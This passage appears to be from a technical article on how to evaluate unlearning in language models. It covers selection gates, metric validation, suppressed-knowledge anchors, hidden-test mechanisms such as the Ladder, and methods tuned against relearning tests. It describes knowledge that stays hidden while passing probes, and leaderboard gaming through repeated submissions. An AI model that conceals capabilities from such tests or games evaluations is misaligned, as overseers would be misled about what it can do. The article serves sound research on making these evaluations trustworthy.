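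Kaleem uses a gate differently, to decide when to stop unlearning. After unlearning facts about invented people, a model has to answer at most 15% of the forget questions correctly, keep at least 80% of its accuracy on retained people, and have a perplexity no more than 1.2 times the original. Kaleem selects the earliest checkpoint that meets all three conditions. Pushing accuracy on the forget questions further below 15% has no benefit under this rule, so it encourages over-unlearning less than a rule that selects the checkpoint with the lowest forget accuracy.

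A rule of this kind must allow for the possibility that nothing qualifies. Gradient difference met the conditions on neither model, and RMU met them on only one. Kaleem fixed the limits before the reported runs, then loosened one for a second round, gave RMU more training steps, and disclosed both changes. That is a reasonable way to handle a rule that proves too strict. Excluding failed runs is riskier. On the smaller model, two of three NPO runs passed, and the comparison of methods uses only those two.

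### How can researchers test a metric?

A careful selection rule won't help much if its metric can't detect whether knowledge is present. Researchers can check the metric on models whose training history they know.

Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 on similar material without those facts. Some models learned from biographies and others from questions or paraphrases. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts. The AUC is the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, had an AUC of 0.79, so it put about 190 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order.

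They also tested whether a metric's verdict survives a stress test. For this they used about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric itself didn't count as unlearned. One test retrains each model on the forget text and compares how quickly the score returns:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\; 1\right)$$

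If the unlearned model's score rises twice as fast as the score of a model that never saw the text, R is 0.5. This means that the metric had declared the knowledge gone too soon. The other test stores the model's numbers at 4-bit precision:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before}}{\text{score after}},\; 1\right)$$

A metric does badly here if the knowledge seems to reappear. (The paper's text labels "before" and "after" the other way round, but then a metric would do well when the knowledge reappeared.)

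| Metric | AUC | Lower precision (Q) | Retraining (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

No metric does best in every column. The truth ratio, which TOFU's forget quality is based on, is the best at separating the two groups but among the worst under retraining. The probability of a paraphrased answer holds up better under retraining but is worse at separating the groups. Robustness alone is not enough, since a metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust but useless. Dorna and colleagues therefore combine the columns with harmonic means, and extraction strength ranks first on the combined score.

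This ranking has two limitations. Which models count as unlearned depends on the metric, so the stress tests evaluate the metrics on somewhat different sets of models. Also, the 60 models used to calculate the AUC had either learned the facts normally or never been trained on them. None had learned the facts and then had them suppressed, which is the case an unlearning metric most needs to detect.

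### Models with knowledge hidden on purpose

Kaleem fills this gap by building suppressed models deliberately. The facts are the birth cities of invented people, and there are three kinds of reference model, or "anchor":

- **Present:** a model that learned the cities and hasn't unlearned them.
- **Absent:** a model trained in the same way, but without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- **Suppressed:** a copy of the present model in which unlearning could change only the upper layers. The lower layers are identical to those of the present model, so whatever they held is still there.

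A test can't certify that knowledge has been removed if it can't distinguish a model that suppresses the knowledge from one that lacks it. Asking questions fails this requirement. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, both very small by current standards, the AUC for distinguishing the two by their answers was between 0.51 and 0.58, even with rephrased questions.

Tests of the model's interior did better, with AUCs from 0.65 to 1.00, where 0.5 means that a test can't distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the city from the activations. A logit lens translates the activations at a middle layer into words. The relearning test trains a model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much its accuracy improves on the other half. The next table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B.

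| Test | Suppressed on purpose | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

(The relearning range for the suppressed models covers GPT-2 as well.)

The results of the probe and relearning tests conflict for RMU. The probe no longer detects the cities, but the model relearns them even faster than the present anchor does. A researcher who used only the probe would have reported removal. For NPO, the conflict is weaker than Kaleem suggests. With 48 people in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so no single NPO result for relearning on this model is two standard errors above 0.5.

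The test in the last row is useful because it requires access only to the model's output probabilities. A model that never learned where someone was born should not assign the true city an especially low probability. All the unlearned models did, which is a sign of over-unlearning. However, the test can't show whether the fact can still be recovered, and it requires a comparison model that never learned the fact.

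Anchors can also expose a bad test. Kaleem had planned to count a change as specific to the forgotten people if their activations moved at least 1.5 times as far as other people's. On GPT-2, that rule rejected a technique that provably removes all linear information about the cities. On Qwen3, it accepted a model that had the cities hidden in its lower layers.

This seems the most direct way to give an unlearning test construct validity, but the evidence covers only one-word facts and one way of hiding them. A method could hide knowledge in a way these anchors don't represent.

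### Hidden prompts and an outside evaluator

Researchers who run their own final test can look at the result, change something and run it again. An outside evaluator can prevent this by keeping the test questions secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this for AILuminate, a test of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. Developers can practise on a public set of prompts, but MLCommons grades their systems on a private set.

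Secret prompts make it hard to train on the test or tune a filter to its exact wording. They don't help much if the public and secret prompts have the same style, because a model that has learned to recognise the style will do well on both. Developers who can submit many versions may also learn about the secret set from the scores alone. They could submit random variations, keep and combine the ones that raise the score, and so fit questions they have never seen.

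Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder to limit this on public leaderboards. It works as follows, for a leaderboard where low accuracy on hazard questions is good:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a team submits a model, the evaluator computes its accuracy on the hidden questions but doesn't reveal it.
3. If the result beats the best published score by more than one step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it.
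4. Otherwise the published score stays as it was.

| Submission | True score on the hidden questions | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 31% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 29% |

The second and fourth models did slightly better than the published best, but the team can't see this, so it can't build on small, lucky improvements. With steps of one point, the published score can change at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. This limits how much the leaderboard can reveal about the hidden questions.

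Blum and Hardt prove that, for a suitable step size, the error in the best published score after *k* submissions on *n* questions is at most of the order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. But the guarantee covers the worst case and is loose for small tests. With 1,000 submissions and the 1,273 questions in WMDP's biology section, the expression is about 0.22, or 22 percentage points before any constant factor. The Ladder may work much better than that in practice, but the proof alone guarantees little for a test of this size.

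Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed the reusable holdout, which lets a researcher ask more varied questions about hidden data. It needs an open set, which she can study freely, and a hidden set that only the system can see. For each model she submits:

1. The system computes the score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, she receives the score on the open set.
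3. If they differ by more, she receives the score on the hidden set, also with noise, and the system deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the hidden set is no longer available.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a model scores 26% on the open set and 27% on the hidden set, she gets 26% back and learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. After a lot of tuning, another model scores 20% on the open set but still 27% on the hidden one. She then receives a figure near 27%, which warns her that she has been fitting the open questions, and only warnings like this use up her budget.

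Both mechanisms protect the estimate of how a model would do on unlimited questions of the same kind. In the earlier notation, they keep *p* − *s* small but don't affect *k* − *p*, so the Ladder would publish an accurate score of 27% for a model that could score 58% under a stress test. An evaluator could run stress tests on the hidden questions and publish those results through the Ladder instead, but the results would then depend on which stress tests the evaluator chose.

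### Methods trained against the stress test

Once researchers agree that unlearning should survive retraining, they will design methods to survive it. A good test should have this effect, but the retraining test then becomes less informative about those methods.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the idea that ordinary unlearning adds one shared mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material. Retraining on part of the material removes this mechanism, so the rest comes back too. Their method tries to create several mechanisms instead. It divides the forget questions into groups A, B and C. The model first forgets A while practising B and C, then forgets A and B while practising C, and finally forgets all three.

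In a simple test with points on a plane, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after the layered version. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 93% and 96% after the two versions. On Zephyr-7B, layering also made RMU more resistant when Qian and colleagues retrained the model on some of the multiple-choice questions and tested it on the others.

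They then retrained the models on ordinary text about the same subjects. For plain RMU, this recovered an average of 5% more than retraining on the questions had. For layered RMU, it recovered 10% more when they retrained on later groups and tested on earlier ones, the direction the method protects best, and 6% more in the other direction. Some of the added protection remained, but the test that resembled the training had overstated it.

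The layered method also shows why passing a relearning test doesn't prove removal. Qian and colleagues attribute the method's strength to its several suppressing mechanisms. Suppression may be a worthwhile defence, but it shouldn't be called removal just because the method did well on a test used to detect removal.

ALMPU is a less clear case. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou describe it as explicitly optimised against fine-tuning attacks. It finds the attention heads (small components within a layer) that respond most to hazardous text, and disturbs their outputs during unlearning. To test it, Tian and Zhou fine-tune the unlearned models on up to 50 examples from the forget set. They report that ALMPU beats the alternatives at every size of attack, and that RMU's "unlearning effect" fell to 51.6% after ten examples.

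ALMPU trained against disturbed activations and was tested with fine-tuning, so it did not train on its exact test. But the two are close in purpose, and testing against a different kind of recovery, such as jailbreaks, would give stronger evidence. The measure of unlearning effect is also flawed. It is 100% minus accuracy on the hazard questions, and higher is supposed to be better. But a model that knows nothing and guesses among four options would have an unlearning effect of about 75%, so anything clearly above that is over-unlearning.

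Researchers can still train against stress tests, but these cases show that the final report needs at least one that played no part in the method's design or tuning. That test should also differ from the others in more than its questions.

### Cost, secrecy and missing references

Stress tests can take a lot of computation. With three groups of questions, Qian and colleagues' evaluation retrains each model six times, once for each group and each pair of groups, so 48 candidate settings would take 288 training runs. A gate can reduce this a lot, because most candidates will fail on quick measures such as MMLU and never reach the stress test. But a quick measure may reject the best candidate.

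Another objection is that some of the most relevant questions are too dangerous to publish, like the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld. Secret questions work well for a final test because nobody can tune on questions they haven't seen, but other researchers then have to trust the evaluator. The evaluator can at least publish the number of questions, their topics and the original model's accuracy on them.

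The hardest problem is that real systems usually have no retrained model for comparison, so nobody can say exactly how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it or how well it would guess.

A partial solution is to teach a large model some invented facts and use them to check which tests detect suppression. However, invented facts may be too easy to remove. When Chew and colleagues applied NPO to real landmarks and to fictitious ones that they had just taught the model, performance on the fictitious ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. Removing recent fine-tuning can be as simple as going back to the earlier model, but knowledge from the original training is mixed with everything else the model learned. Failure on invented facts is therefore probably enough reason to reject a test, but a test that works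 on them might still fail on real facts.

### A protocol for one unlearning paper

Suppose that a researcher has a new method and wants to claim that it makes hazardous biology hard to recover from Zephyr-7B, even for someone who has the weights. She could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the tests.** She teaches copies of the model some invented facts, suppresses them in some copies, and trains others without them. She drops any recovery test that can't tell these copies apart.
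2. **Divide the data.** She groups WMDP's biology questions by topic and puts about 424 in the validation set and 849 in the test set. She also divides MMLU, and a few hundred harmless questions on neighbouring topics that experts have checked.
3. **Fix the rule and the search.** Before training anything, she publishes her 48 settings and the rule below. Each rival method gets the same number of trials.
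4. **Apply a gate.** A candidate must keep 98% of its MMLU accuracy and 80% of its accuracy on neighbouring topics, and score below 35% on the hazard questions. Going further below 35% earns nothing.
5. **Choose by recovery.** She briefly trains the remaining candidates on general web text and picks the one that regains the least.
6. **Test once.** She uses the test questions, in both multiple-choice and written form, and two recovery methods that she hasn't used before: jailbreaks, and training on background biology that doesn't contain the answers.

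She also runs the final test on one rejected candidate, the one with the best score on the ordinary benchmark. This adds little work and shows whether her selection rule made a difference.

Here is how it might look for four of the candidates, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | MMLU kept | Neighbouring topics kept | Hazard accuracy | After web-text training | Final test, best recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
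| A | 99% | 92% | 26% | 61% | 57% |
| B | 98% | 85% | 31% | 38% | 42% |
| C | 98% | 48% | 29% | – | – |
| D | 83% | 40% | 25% | – | – |

Ordinary tuning on WMDP and MMLU would choose A. The gate removes C and D because they have lost too much harmless biology knowledge, and B then does best on the recovery test. In the final test, accuracy recovers to 57% for A and 42% for B. The 15-point difference, *k*(*b*) − *k*(*r*), is the effect of the selection rule. None of the published stress tests measured this effect.

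B's result is 4 points worse in the final test than in validation. Some of that gap may be the winner's curse, and some may come from the different recovery methods. She can say that the knowledge is harder to recover from B than from A, but she can't say that it was removed. She has no model that never learned the biology, so she can't tell whether such a model would also reach 42%.

If she loosens the gate and tries C after seeing these results, the final test will have influenced her choice. She will then need new questions and another unused recovery method before she can report how well C does.
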